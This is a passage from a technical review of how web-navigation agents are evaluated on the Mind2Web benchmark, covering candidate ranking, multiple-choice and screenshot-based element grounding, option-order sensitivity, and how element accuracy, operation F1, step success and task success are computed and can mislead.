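Generation also worked better on small pages. In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2023) trained models to write actions such as `type(ref=5, "username@email.com")`, where the number identifies an element. Their best model completed 51.8% of the MiniWoB tasks after training on 12,000 demonstrations. To choose an element, it only had to write a short number, which is much easier than reproducing a piece of HTML.

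Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *ScribeAgent* that part of the gain does not come from asking questions. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recordings of people using business software and other websites, then tested it on Mind2Web without further training. When the model wrote its own answer, its step success rate on new tasks was 35.6%. In a second run, a program replaced that answer with the first candidate in the ranked list that contained the element the model had written, and step success rose to 51.2%.

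Shen and colleagues list this second result under multi-stage question answering, but the model didn't answer any lettered questions. Its operation F1 was 52.9 in both runs, which is consistent with only the element having changed. Often the model had named an element nested inside the right one, and the substitution corrected this. Some of multiple choice's advantage in the 2023 comparison may come from a similar effect, since its options are always elements the ranker has already selected.

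### One long list

Later systems mostly drop the elimination rounds. Prune4Web (Zhang et al.) gives the model a single list of candidates, each with an ID, and the model replies with an action, an ID and any text to type. With 20 candidates, the model answers one question instead of the up to five that MindAct's procedure would require. Using a single list also removes the risk that an early round discards the target, but the model has to compare more elements at once.

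This can be very difficult for small models. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a two-billion-parameter model on the same Mind2Web steps with up to 16 or up to 64 candidates. They had fine-tuned it on general decision tasks, but not on Mind2Web. In one format, the joint format, the model received the whole list and answered with a label. In the other, it scored each candidate without access to the rest. The table shows accuracy first on steps where the list included a correct element, then on all steps.

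| Method | Target present, 16 | Target present, 64 | All steps, 16 | All steps, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint list, answer by label | 26.3% | 8.5% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate scores, linear output | 23.2% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 14.1% |

The longer list contained a correct element on 86% of steps, up from 71%, yet both methods did worse overall. The joint format was slightly better with 16 candidates and much worse with 64. This supports keeping each question short, as MindAct does, at least for a small model that hasn't been trained on the task.

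Training changes the results considerably. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, fine-tuned models with four and eight billion parameters on web data that included Mind2Web's training set. Their models received a page image with up to 64 numbered boxes and wrote actions such as `click(12)`. The smaller model reached a step success rate of 46.2% on new tasks. The test was easier than the original in one respect, because the right element was always among the boxes.

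Gan and colleagues also tried reading the decision directly from the model's internal states. They added small components, called decision heads, that assigned probabilities to the action types and boxes before the model wrote anything. Used alone, the heads did worse than writing on all three Mind2Web splits, scoring 39.7% on new tasks with the smaller model. The researchers then used the heads' choice only when their combined probability was at least 0.5, and otherwise had the model write the action. This combination scored 47.6% on new tasks and 44.0% on new websites, where writing alone scored 40.9%. With the larger model, it did slightly worse than writing alone on new tasks and better on the other two splits.

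In 2023, a small model did badly when it had to write out an element in full. That result doesn't show that choosing is always better than generating, because a model that writes a box number is also choosing from a list.

### Option order and option letters

MindAct groups elements at random, so the result could depend on which ones appear together. Deng and colleagues repeated the test five times with different random seeds. The largest model's average step success rate was 51.9% on new tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was below 1 point for all three Flan-T5 sizes on all three splits.

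This shows that the overall score is stable, but individual choices could still vary a lot. The new-task split has roughly 1,800 steps. If the outcome never changed on half of them and was a coin toss on the other half, the standard deviation of the overall score would be only about 0.8 points, because the changes would mostly cancel out. The real models were probably more consistent than that, but the test can't confirm it.

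*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes this kind of hidden instability in decision models, which return probabilities for a set of options in a single pass. When two such models answered the same questions eight times in different orders, the set of questions they had failed at least once grew by 27.3% to 28.5%, while their accuracy hardly changed.

Li (2026), in *Seeing the Options*, measured how often reordering the candidates changed a model's answer on Mind2Web steps. Each step had up to 16 candidates, shown as small cut-outs of the page image, and Li presented them in five different orders. An ordinary four-billion-parameter chat model changed its answer on 78% to 79% of the steps, depending on the split. A published decision model based on it did so on 51% to 54% of the steps, and on 8% to 10% after it was fine-tuned on Mind2Web steps.

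Even then, some of the fine-tuned model's choices depended on the order of the candidates. On one step, it picked the correct "Get Started" button in two orders and an arrow icon in the other three. On new websites, it was 89.5% accurate in the original order but was right in all five orders on only 84.4% of steps. These accuracies are much higher than MindAct's because each list was short and Li's test was built differently. Li's alternative processed each candidate with the request but without the other candidates, so order could not affect the answer, but it was 2.5 points less accurate on new websites.

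Researchers partly disagree about the cause. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) attributes the effect largely to a model's built-in tendency to choose certain option letters. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models given 160 options tended to choose those near the beginning, even when the researchers reversed the numbering, which suggests that position is the cause. Both explanations could be true, with letters mattering more in short lists and position more in long ones. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) suggests that the bias has most influence when a model is unsure between its top options. In MindAct, this would be in the later rounds, where every option has already been chosen in an earlier round.

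Elimination can also make the effect of option order worse. *Consider, Then Choose* criticises other elimination methods for discarding options based on a list whose order affects the result. The criticism also applies to MindAct, which doesn't reconsider an element that lost in its group because of its position.

Because None is always option A, a model that favours the letter A or the first position will reject too many groups, which will look like caution. GPT-3.5 did choose None too often. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model treating the task as impossible to finish on the current page, but a preference for A could also have contributed. Moving None to another letter would be a simple way to test this.

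### Two adaptations

AgentBench keeps the format but requires the model to write a thought before its answer, and each of the three worked examples includes one. In the minivan example, the thought is that the search is already set to Brooklyn and the pick-up date comes next. This is meant to make the model compare the history with the goal before it chooses a letter.

The thought in the air-fare example is less helpful. The reason given is that no element lets the user set a date or view the fare, but option C contains the "Dates*" label. The answer None may well be right, but the thought doesn't explain what is wrong with C.

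Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of candidates to ten, presented five at a time, so a step takes at most three questions. They note that their GPT-3.5 results can differ from the original ones because of the shorter list and the different prompt. Because they changed both at once, comparing their results with the original ones doesn't show whether writing a thought helps.

The UK AI Security Institute's version, part of Inspect, its open-source framework for testing models, tests only the large model. The program downloads the scores the original ranker gave each element instead of running the ranker, then prunes the page around the highest-ranked elements. This saves computation and means every model starts from the same ranking. Option A is always "None", and the candidates start at B. Inspect's documentation doesn't mention elimination rounds.

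The Inspect version uses Mind2Web's training set by default to focus on the choice of action rather than the ranking, though one part of the documentation lists the new-domain split as the default. The ranker learned from the training set, so it probably finds the target more often there than on the test splits. A model trained on Mind2Web may also have seen the answers. Comparing an Inspect score with the published results therefore requires knowing which split the score comes from.

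### Whether the format favours models trained on it

The developer of the Inspect version argues that Mind2Web's unusual question format may favour models trained on it. On new tasks, GPT-4 reached a step success rate of 41.7% in Inspect, while the much smaller Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned by Deng and colleagues, reached 52.0%. The developer suspects that the way the prompt presents earlier actions and options lowered GPT-4's score, and that the test may understate what general-purpose models can do on websites. The documentation labels this as the opinion of someone who is not a machine-learning practitioner.

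Some of the evidence supports the objection. In the Inspect run, GPT-4o mini picked the right element on 42.9% of steps but completed only 17.4% of steps correctly. On roughly six in ten of the steps where it found the right element, it was marked wrong on the operation or its value, possibly in part because of the required answer format. Li's results also show that training on Mind2Web questions removes most of a model's sensitivity to the order of options, an advantage that a model without this training lacks.

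Familiarity with multiple-choice questions isn't enough for a model to do well at this task. Flan-T5's original training included such questions, yet the XL model scored only 10.8% on new tasks without fine-tuning on Mind2Web. Fine-tuning raised the score to 52.0%, but it taught the model about HTML, websites and this particular format all at once, so the gain doesn't show how much came from learning the format.

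The ScribeAgent result is more informative, because that model had no training on Mind2Web and wrote its answers in its own format. With the substitution of candidates, it came within a point of Flan-T5 XL on new tasks and was more than 11 points ahead on new websites and new domains. A model can therefore score well without practice on the lettered questions. But ScribeAgent had extensive training on other web tasks, so we can't infer from its result how well GPT-4 would have done with a different prompt. Testing GPT-4 on the same steps and candidates in several formats would be a more direct way to find out.

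## Showing the candidates on a screenshot

MindAct gives the language model only text. But developers design web pages to be looked at, and much of what helps a visitor find the right button is missing from the HTML or hard to recover from it. Since 2024, many researchers have therefore given the model a screenshot of the page, either with the text or in place of it. The model then needs a way to indicate which part of the screenshot it is selecting, and the choice of method has affected scores about as much as the screenshot itself.

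### What the HTML leaves out

*Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (Kil, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of three steps that MindAct got wrong in a Mind2Web task. The task is to rent the cheapest truck for four people, with pick-up at JFK airport at 11 am on March 27. In the first example, the menu for the pick-up time has no name in the HTML, only the generic role "combobox". On the screen it sits next to the pick-up date, so a visitor knows what it is for, but the two can be far apart in the code. At a later step, the agent must tick "4+" under the number of passengers, but the page also has a button that reads "Extra 4". The next step has two identical "Select" buttons, and only the prices beside them show which truck is cheaper.

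The action history also has gaps. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the website had filled in the drop-off date by itself, so the history had no record of it. The history also left out an earlier click on a "No" button, because the button had no text of its own. Both facts were visible in the screenshot.

For *Multimodal Mind2Web*, Zheng and colleagues matched the saved HTML of each step with a screenshot from the original recordings. The browser calculates a rectangle, called a bounding box, for every element it draws. A program can use these boxes to find an HTML element in the screenshot, or to find which element lies under a given point.

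Screenshots also take fewer tokens than raw HTML. One page with 423 elements would take 186,490 tokens as HTML but only 1,445 as an image for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. However, the saved screenshots show the whole page, including the parts a visitor would have to scroll to see. *SeeClick* (2024) mentions captures of 1,920 by 12,000 pixels, in which a single button is tiny.

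### SeeAct: from a description to an element

Zheng and colleagues built an agent called SeeAct that divides each step into two parts. First, GPT-4V receives the task, the history and the screenshot, but no HTML, and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. The agent then has to find the element that this description refers to, which researchers call grounding. The operation and the value are fairly easy to extract from the description, but the element is not. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of finding it.

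To identify an element by its attributes, GPT-4V outputs the element's type and the exact text on it, and a program searches the DOM for a match without needing a ranker. If several elements match, the program prompts GPT-4V to choose one.

When the candidates are given as a textual list, MindAct's ranker supplies 50 of them, and GPT-4V answers multiple-choice questions about their HTML with the screenshot also available. Each question covers up to 17 candidates instead of five, so the first round takes three questions instead of ten.

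To label the candidates, the program draws a red box around each one in the screenshot and puts a number at the box's bottom-left corner. GPT-4V outputs the number of its target, or "NA" if the target has no box.

For comparison, human annotators read GPT-4V's descriptions and identified the matching elements. The table shows step success rates on a sample of 30 tasks from each split.

| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
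|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Labels on the image | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Textual list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human annotators | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GPT-4V usually described the right next action, but grounding, which matches that description to a page element, often failed. Even with the textual list, it failed on between a third and a half of the steps that the annotators could match. The annotators' figures are a high upper bound, since a person can make sense of a vague description and pick elements that the ranker missed. Each sample has only about 200 steps, so the difference between attributes and labels may be due to chance, but the textual list's lead is too large to be.

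Searching by attributes failed because many elements have no text, or have their text in a neighbouring element, so the search found nothing or the wrong element. The failure of the labels is more surprising, because drawing numbers on ordinary photographs had worked well for GPT-4V. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the description was right but the label was wrong. In 54% of them, the target had no label, and GPT-4V made one up instead of answering "NA". In the other 46%, GPT-4V located the right box but gave a neighbour's number, for example 10 instead of 11. Elements on web pages are close together, so a number at the corner of one box is often just as near to another.

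Correcting the invented labels would not have raised the score, even though they look like the worse fault, because "NA" fails the step just as MindAct's None option does. Better reading could have fixed only the mislinked labels. There are also more unlabelled targets than the ranker's misses seem to explain. Labels scored 38 to 51 points lower than the annotators, and 54% of that gap is over 20 points, while the ranker misses only 11% to 15% of targets. Perhaps some boxes or numbers did not show up properly in the image.

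The style of the labels mattered somewhat. In a separate test, the step success rate was 24.3% with numbers at the bottom left and 17.2% with single letters in the same place. Every style scored well below the textual list.

The list of candidates cannot distinguish elements with identical HTML. On one page with three identical "Schedule" buttons, GPT-4V could not tell which option referred to which button, and in such cases it tended to choose the first option. Labels on the image were meant to solve this problem.

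On the same samples, GPT-4 without images scored 32.3%, 27.0% and 29.7%, so SeeAct with the textual list was 6 to 12 points better. Some of this gain may come from describing the action before choosing, or from the larger groups, rather than from the screenshot. Screenshots don't help every model, however. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2, an image-and-text model, on Mind2Web, and it reached 47.0% on new tasks, while their fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL reached 53.5% with text alone. They suspect that BLIP-2's image component was too weak for the fine detail of a web page, and that some training screenshots were faulty.

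SeeAct with the textual list also scored lower than Flan-T5 XL on the three full test splits (40.2%, 32.4% and 36.8% against 53.5%, 41.1% and 38.9%), but it scored higher on live websites.

### Adding an element's neighbours

Kil and colleagues kept MindAct's two stages and its text options, and used the screenshot mainly to find out which elements belong together. Developers tend to put related elements side by side on the screen, even when they are separated in the code.

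For each candidate, a program picks the five nearest elements, measured between the centres of their bounding boxes. The ranker receives the HTML text of the candidate and its five neighbours, along with a list of numbers for each of the six that summarises how its part of the screenshot looks. An image model pretrained on web pages produces these numbers. Extra position codes mark which text goes with which image region and how near each neighbour is. In the second stage, the program adds the neighbours' text to each multiple-choice option, so the unnamed menu in the truck task now comes with "Pick-up Mar22" attached.

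Both systems in the table use the small Flan-T5 base model to make the choice.

| Step success rate | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 41.1% | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| With neighbours' text | 44.5% | 31.5% | 32.0% |
| With neighbours' text and image features | 46.0% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

About two thirds of the gain on new tasks came from the neighbours' text alone, so that text helped the model more than the element's appearance did. Replacing the neighbours with five elements drawn at random from the page made both stages perform worse than plain MindAct. Ten neighbours gave lower accuracy than five, presumably because the more distant ones are less related to the candidate.

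The ranker improved most at the top of its list. Recall@1 on new tasks rose from 25.4% to 38.4%, but Recall@50 only from 88.9% to 90.1%. The new ranker also raised element accuracy from 42.0% to 46.0% without any change to the second stage. This is a little odd given the small gain in Recall@50, because MindAct shuffles all 50 candidates before forming its questions, so a better order shouldn't matter in itself. Perhaps the other 49 candidates were easier to rule out.

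The gain shrank to 2.5 points on new websites and 1.5 points on new domains. The layout patterns that the model learned from the training sites may only partly apply to other sites.

### Reading the choice before the model writes it

Numbered boxes work much better with models trained to use them, such as those that Gan and colleagues trained on 213,000 web steps. By the time such a model starts to write an action, it has already processed the goal, the history and the whole image. Gan and colleagues reasoned that its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of its input, should therefore already contain the decision. Their decision heads read the decision from these hidden states.

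1. A program cuts a window of 1,280 by 1,000 pixels out of the screenshot, at a random height that keeps the target visible. It draws up to 64 numbered boxes, around the target, any other acceptable elements and random elements.
2. The model processes the goal, the history, the image and a list of possible texts, such as phrases from the goal and the entries of menus.
3. One head gives a probability to each of eleven action types. Another averages the hidden states for the image patches inside each box and uses the average to score the box. A third chooses a text from the list, or a special WRITE option that leaves the wording to the model.
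4. The program multiplies the probabilities of the chosen type, box and text to get a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, it carries out the heads' choice. Otherwise the model writes the action as usual.

Suppose the heads give CLICK a probability of 0.95 and box 12 a probability of 0.60. A click needs no text, so the confidence is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the program clicks box 12 immediately. If box 12's probability were only 0.50, the confidence would be 0.475, below the threshold, and the model would write its own answer, which might still be to click box 12. Handing the step back to the model adds little computation because the model continues from what it has already computed.

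Gan and colleagues trained the heads after the main model and left the main model unchanged, so its written answers stayed as good as before. When they trained both together, the written answers got worse on all their snapshot tests, by up to 4.9 points.

With a threshold of 0.5, the step success rate on new websites rose from 44.5% to 46.3% for the eight-billion-parameter model and from 40.9% to 44.0% for the four-billion-parameter model. The benefit depends on using the heads only where their confidence is high. With the smaller model, the heads were used for 37% of steps and were right on 68.6% of them, while written answers would have been right on 60.3%. On the remaining steps, the written answers were right 29.4% of the time, so a low confidence score is a fairly good sign that a step is difficult. Nearly all of the gain came from typing and selecting, not from clicking.

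The wrong boxes are also easier to reject than MindAct's candidates, because most are random page elements that no ranker has picked as relevant. Gan and colleagues also report scores that count a step as failed if its target could not be shown. By this measure, the smaller model improves from 41.1% to 43.1% on new websites, and the larger from 45.0% to 46.3%.

On 174 tasks in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, the method raised the share of completed tasks from 12.5% to 13.8% with the smaller model and from 13.6% to 14.6% with the larger. That is about two more tasks for each model, and all of the gain came from tasks whose wording followed a pattern in the training data.

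### Pointing at the screen

A model can also work without candidates by giving the coordinates of the point to click. It then needs no ranker, list of options or numbers on the image, and the right element can't be filtered out before the model chooses. But the model can give coordinates that fall on empty space.

When a model outputs coordinates instead of naming an element, scoring its choice requires a different definition of a correct element. *SeeClick* counts an element as correct if the predicted point falls inside the bounding box of the recorded element. *Attention-driven GUI Grounding* (2024), which locates the target without fine-tuning the model, applies the same rule. *SpiritSight Agent* (2025) states that element accuracy is the same as click accuracy for agents that work from images.

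Element accuracy means slightly different things for agents that read HTML and agents that click on a screenshot, because a click counts as correct if it lands inside the recorded element's box. If an HTML agent picks text nested inside the right button, the choice counts only if that text is on the list of acceptable elements, while a click on the same text always counts. If the recorded element is a large block, a click on an unrelated button inside it also counts. A click on the words beside a checkbox can fail, even though it would tick the box on many websites.

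Some other benchmarks use much looser matching rules. *SpiritSight Agent* describes a rule that counts two taps as matching if the distance between them is within 14% of the screen. In a window 1,280 pixels wide, 14% of the width is about 180 pixels, which would cover several days in a typical booking calendar.

Researchers also have to decide how much of the page to show. *SeeClick* describes full-page captures as impractical for the models of the time and unlike the way people work. Researchers usually crop the page to a window that contains the target. The model then doesn't have to decide whether to scroll, which isn't one of Mind2Web's three operations anyway, and it doesn't see any competing elements outside the window. An agent that predicts coordinates therefore also gets some help from the answer key, although it has no candidate list.

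The Mind2Web test in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) uses a mixed form. The agent receives a screenshot with numbered boxes and a text description of each box, and replies with Python code. A program runs the code and passes the resulting coordinates to the scoring function.

Early coordinate models did badly on Mind2Web. Zheng and colleagues tested CogAgent without fine-tuning it on the dataset, and it had a step success rate of 13.4% on new websites. The model from *SeeClick* reached 16.4%. Later models were trained far more on locating things on screens. Gan and colleagues list 54.6% for one of them, Aguvis 7B, well above their own models with numbered boxes. The systems saw different amounts of the page, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a model doesn't need a candidate list to do well.

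### Right actions that the model samples but doesn't choose

A coordinate model normally gives only its most likely action, known as its greedy answer. Running it several times on the same question with some randomness often produces different actions, one of which may be right. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these actions as a new candidate list, which comes from the agent itself instead of a ranker.

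At each step, Bel collects the greedy answer and eight random samples and merges those that are practically the same. It then draws each remaining action on its own copy of the screenshot, as a translucent red circle where the click would land. A second model, Jev, is a decision model that accepts images. It receives each copy with the task and the history and returns the probability that the action is correct.

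Bel replaces the greedy answer only if its probability p₀ is below a threshold τ and the best alternative p* leads it by at least a margin m:

p₀ < τ and p* − p₀ ≥ m

For GUI-R1-3B, a three-billion-parameter model trained to operate screens, τ was 0.8 and m was 0. If Jev gives the greedy answer 0.30 and another action 0.70, Bel switches. If Jev gives them 0.85 and 0.95, Bel keeps the greedy answer, because it is probably right and switching could replace it with a wrong one. Fan and colleagues chose these settings on screenshots from Android phones and didn't adjust them for Mind2Web.

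The table shows mean step success rates over the three splits of *Multimodal Mind2Web*. A step counted as successful only if the click landed inside the right element and the operation and any value were correct.

| How the action is chosen | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 38.0% | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote of the nine answers | 42.5% | 49.8% | 20.4% |
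| Qwen3-VL-8B as judge, same marks | 46.0% | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| Bel | 50.8% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Perfect choice among the nine | 63.2% | 68.1% | 38.2% |

On about a quarter of all steps (63.2 − 38.0 = 25.2 points), GUI-R1-3B produced the right action in one of its samples but not as its greedy answer. Bel recovered about half of these steps for GUI-R1-3B, 70% of the corresponding steps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 28% for GUI-R1-7B. In a good part of the cases where a model seems unable to find the right element, it can therefore find the element but doesn't choose it as its greedy answer.

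A correct answer among nine attempts does not show that the model could reliably identify the target, because some attempts will be right by luck on a page with a limited number of plausible targets. Majority voting, which relies on the model's own preferences, recovered only 4.5 of the 25.2 points. The rest of Bel's gain depends on which second model judges the candidates. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge, GUI-R1-3B reached only 41.1%, even though that judge is much larger than the 8B one in the table. Qwen3-VL-235B had to state its probability for each candidate as a number from 0 to 100, and across the screen benchmarks it gave 56% of the candidates exactly 95, so its scores often provided no basis for choosing between them.

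In tests on six other benchmarks, Jev did significantly worse when the click was written out as coordinates alongside the screenshot instead of drawn on it as a circle. The circle's size and colour hardly mattered. In one of these tests, on a tablet, the task was a trip to Rome, but the destination field still contained Beijing. Bel tapped the destination field first, while every other selection method in the comparison tapped "Search", which sounds like a sensible next action when described in words.

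Bel's marks also avoid the main difficulty that GPT-4V had with SeeAct's labels. Each image has at most one mark, so the model has no number to link to the wrong box and no label to invent. The method needs a separate query for every distinct action, an average of 4.7 per step, on top of the eight extra samples. Fan and colleagues put the cost of the queries at $0.83 per thousand steps. No method of choosing among GUI-R1-3B's nine answers can help on the 36.8% of steps where all nine were wrong. These steps include 363, out of 6,418 in the three splits, that had no screenshot or no target in view and so counted as failures whatever the model did.

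## How an answer is scored

The model's answer always consists of an element and an operation, and a program compares both with the recorded action. Deng and colleagues report each model's element accuracy, operation F1, step success rate and task success rate. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### The four metrics

Element accuracy is the simplest. A step scores 1 if the model picks an acceptable element and 0 if it doesn't.

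Operation F1 measures the overlap in words between the predicted operation and the recorded one, including any value. If the prediction has p words, the recorded operation has r words, and they share m words, then

precision = m / p

recall = m / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (p + r)

Suppose the recorded operation is TYPE "Brooklyn Central" and the model answers TYPE "Brooklyn". The prediction has two words, the recorded operation has three, and they share two, so F1 is 0.8. A click has no value, so on a recorded click the model gets 1 for answering CLICK and 0 for anything else.

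A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are right. Taken strictly, this requires an F1 of 1, so TYPE "Brooklyn" would fail. Let s_it be 1 if step t of task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. With N tasks, of which task i has n_i steps,

step success rate = (1/N) Σ_i [ (1/n_i) Σ_t s_it ]

task success rate = (1/N) Σ_i [ s_i1 × s_i2 × … × s_in_i ]

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every step in the task succeeds. Element accuracy and operation F1 are averaged the same way as the step success rate, first over the steps of each task and then over the tasks.

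### Which elements count as right

A button often contains other elements, and clicking any of them has the same effect as clicking the button. For example, a developer might write the search button as `<button><span>Find cars</span></button>`. If the demonstrator's click landed on the span and the model picks the button, marking the model wrong would be unfair.

Deng and colleagues therefore use a rule to find equivalent elements. A program starts at the recorded element and moves up the DOM tree to the nearest clickable element, which may be the recorded element itself. It accepts that clickable element and all its visible descendants inside its box on the screen. In the example, both the button and the span are acceptable, whichever one the demonstrator clicked.

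The condition about the box probably matters most for drop-down menus. A menu entry can be nested inside the menu's heading in the HTML even though the browser draws it below the heading. Clicking the entry does something different from clicking the heading, and the condition distinguishes the two.

The researchers manually checked 100 cases in which the rule had moved up to a different element, and they report that these confirmed the rule. If they found no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. But this check can only find elements that the rule wrongly accepts, not equivalent elements that it misses, such as a second link to the same page elsewhere in the tree.

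The rule could also count wrong choices as correct on some pages. For example, a rental site might make the whole panel for each car clickable and put a separate "Details" link inside it. If the recorded click was on the panel, the rule also counts the "Details" link as correct, even though it may open something else.

### Scoring an invented rental

The following five-step task is invented. The user wants to rent a car in Brooklyn from April 5th and is 22 years old.

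| Step | Recorded action | Model's answer | Element | Operation F1 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TYPE "Brooklyn" in the location box | The same | Right | 1 | Succeeds |
| 2 | CLICK the suggestion "Brooklyn, NY" | The same | Right | 1 | Succeeds |
| 3 | CLICK April 5 in the calendar | CLICK April 6 | Wrong | 1 | Fails |
| 4 | SELECT "22" in the age menu | SELECT "25" in the age menu | Right | 0.5 | Fails |
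| 5 | CLICK the "Find cars" button | CLICK the span inside the button | Right | 1 | Succeeds |

Element accuracy is 4/5, operation F1 is 4.5/5, step success is 3/5 and task success is 0. Operation F1 is 90% even though the model got the car rental day and the driver's age wrong.

Operation F1 is high because it doesn't depend on the element. At step 3 the model gets full marks for clicking, even though it clicked the wrong date. At step 4 it gets half marks for using SELECT with the wrong value. The wrong age doesn't lower element accuracy, because the age menu is a single element whatever the model selects from it.

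### Averaging by task or over all steps

Suppose the test has one other task, with ten steps, and the model gets nine of them right. Its step success is 60% on the rental and 90% on the longer task. Averaging by task gives

(60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%

Pooling all the steps gives

(3 + 9) / (5 + 10) = 80%

Task success is zero either way, because each task has at least one wrong step.

Deng and colleagues average step scores within each task and then across tasks, which is called a macro average. Every task has the same weight, so a step counts for more in a short task than in a long one. If the steps from all tasks were pooled instead, long tasks would count for more because they have more steps. Neither method is wrong, but averaging by task seems closer to what users care about, which is getting tasks done.

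The difference matters when people compare scores from different papers, because not all papers make clear which average they use. Fan and colleagues state that they average over the steps of each task and then over the tasks. *Ponder & Press* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes step success as measured "among all steps", which suggests pooling but might not mean it. Pooling raises a model's score if it does better on long tasks than on short ones, as in this example, and lowers it if the model does worse on long tasks.

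### How step errors compound

Flan-T5 XL had a step success rate of 52.0% on new tasks, which average 7.3 steps across Mind2Web as a whole. If every step had the same chance of success and errors were independent, the share of tasks with every step right would be about

0.52^7.3 ≈ 0.8%

The reported task success rate is 5.2%, more than six times as high. The difference has two likely causes.

Tasks vary in length. If an agent gets each step right 52% of the time, it completes a three-step task 14% of the time and a twelve-step task almost never. If half of all tasks had three steps and half had twelve, the average length would be 7.5 steps. A task of that length would succeed less than 1% of the time, but about 7% of all tasks would succeed, nearly all of them short ones.

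Errors also tend to cluster. A model may get every step right on a well-labelled website and make errors throughout on another. A model that gets 90% of steps right in half the tasks and 14% in the other half still averages 52%, but with seven steps per task it would complete about 24% of tasks.

Varied length alone might explain the gap for Flan-T5 XL. It doesn't fully explain the results in *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), which tested the SeeAct agent with GPT-4o on the cleaned release.

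| Model and split | Step success | Average steps per task | Task success if errors were independent | Reported task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, new tasks | 52.0% | 7.3 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4o, new websites | 49.9% | 7.2 | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4o, new domains | 53.7% | 5.9 | 2.6% | 19.5% |

With an independent 49.9% chance of success on each step, SeeAct would complete only 12.4% of tasks even if every task had just three steps. It completed 15.8%, so its errors must have clustered to some extent. In the table, two systems with about the same step success differ threefold in task success. Part of that difference may come from the data, since the cleaned release leaves out some tasks.

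To complete half of all tasks with independent errors, a model would need a step success rate of

0.5^(1/7.3) ≈ 91%

and to complete 90% of them, it would need 98.6%. Clustered errors would lower these requirements.

Compounding also means a small gain in step success can produce a much larger relative gain in task success. Verma and colleagues added one recorded example from the same website to SeeAct's prompt. On new websites, step success rose from 49.9% to 53.9%, a relative gain of 8%. Task success rose from 15.8% to 22.5%, a relative gain of 42%.

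Low task success rates depend on very few completed tasks. The smaller Flan-T5 Large scored 7.1% on new tasks and XL scored 5.2%, although XL had the better step success rate (52.0% against 50.3%). The split has 252 tasks, so the difference is 18 completed tasks against 13, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's 2.0% is one task out of 50. Step success is a much steadier basis for comparing models at this level.

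### Always answering CLICK

Most recorded actions are clicks, so a model can get a high operation F1 by choosing click every time. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a two-model agent. GPT-4o received the screenshot, chose the operation and described the target in words, and a smaller model found the target's coordinates. The researchers then replaced every operation with CLICK and left the coordinates unchanged.

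| | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation F1, GPT-4o's own operations | 72.6% | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| Operation F1, always CLICK | 83.5% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| Step success, GPT-4o's own operations | 37.0% | 36.8% | 39.4% |
| Step success, always CLICK | 32.7% | 32.2% | 35.5% |

A model that always answers CLICK scores 1 on each recorded click and 0 on each TYPE or SELECT, so its F1 is the share of clicks in each task, averaged across tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below this baseline on all three splits, with 76.2% to 79.2%.

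GPT-4o's own operations gave a lower F1 than always answering CLICK but a higher step success rate, because an operation affects step success only if the element is right. On new tasks, the agent found the right element on 42.8% of steps. On those steps, GPT-4o's operation was right about 86% of the time (37.0 / 42.8), compared with 76% for always answering CLICK. On the other steps, the F1 of GPT-4o's operations was only about 62%, but those steps had already failed because the agent picked the wrong element.

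Wang and colleagues moved operation F1 to their supplementary material to avoid misleading readers, and they argue that step success should be the main measure. That seems right, because a high operation F1 is weak evidence of skill unless it is clearly above the score from always predicting CLICK on the same data.

Step success has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that can only click loses just four to five points in this test, but it could complete hardly any bookings, because nearly all of them require typing a city or selecting an option. In snapshot evaluation, its task success would be zero on every task with a TYPE or SELECT step.

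An agent without any skill scores much lower on element accuracy, at least when it has to point at the screen. When Wang and colleagues had the agent always click the centre of the image, it scored between 0.6% and 1.6%.

### What the supplied history hides

In the invented rental, the model clicked April 6 at step 3, but snapshot evaluation still starts step 4 with April 5 selected.

On a live website, the page would show April 6. The agent might miss the error and rent the car for the wrong day, or it might notice, reopen the calendar and correct the date. Snapshot evaluation doesn't test which of these the agent would do.

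These omissions can make step success too high, because the model faces every step after a mistake as though the mistake hadn't happened. They don't inflate task success, because a model that gets every step right would have produced the recorded history itself, apart from equivalent elements. But they can make task success too low, because one wrong step fails the task even if the model would have corrected it or the step was part of another valid route through the site.

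A snapshot task success rate of 15.8% means that the model reproduced the demonstrator's actions from start to finish on 15.8% of tasks. It isn't an estimate of the agent's success rate on the live websites, which could be higher or lower.

### Different rules for the same answer

Researchers have adapted the scoring to agents that point at a screenshot, and their rules differ. The table compares the original rules with two sets that Fan and colleagues used in 2026. They applied the stricter set to Mind2Web and the looser set, published with the GUI-R1 models, to six other test sets of phone, web and desktop screens.

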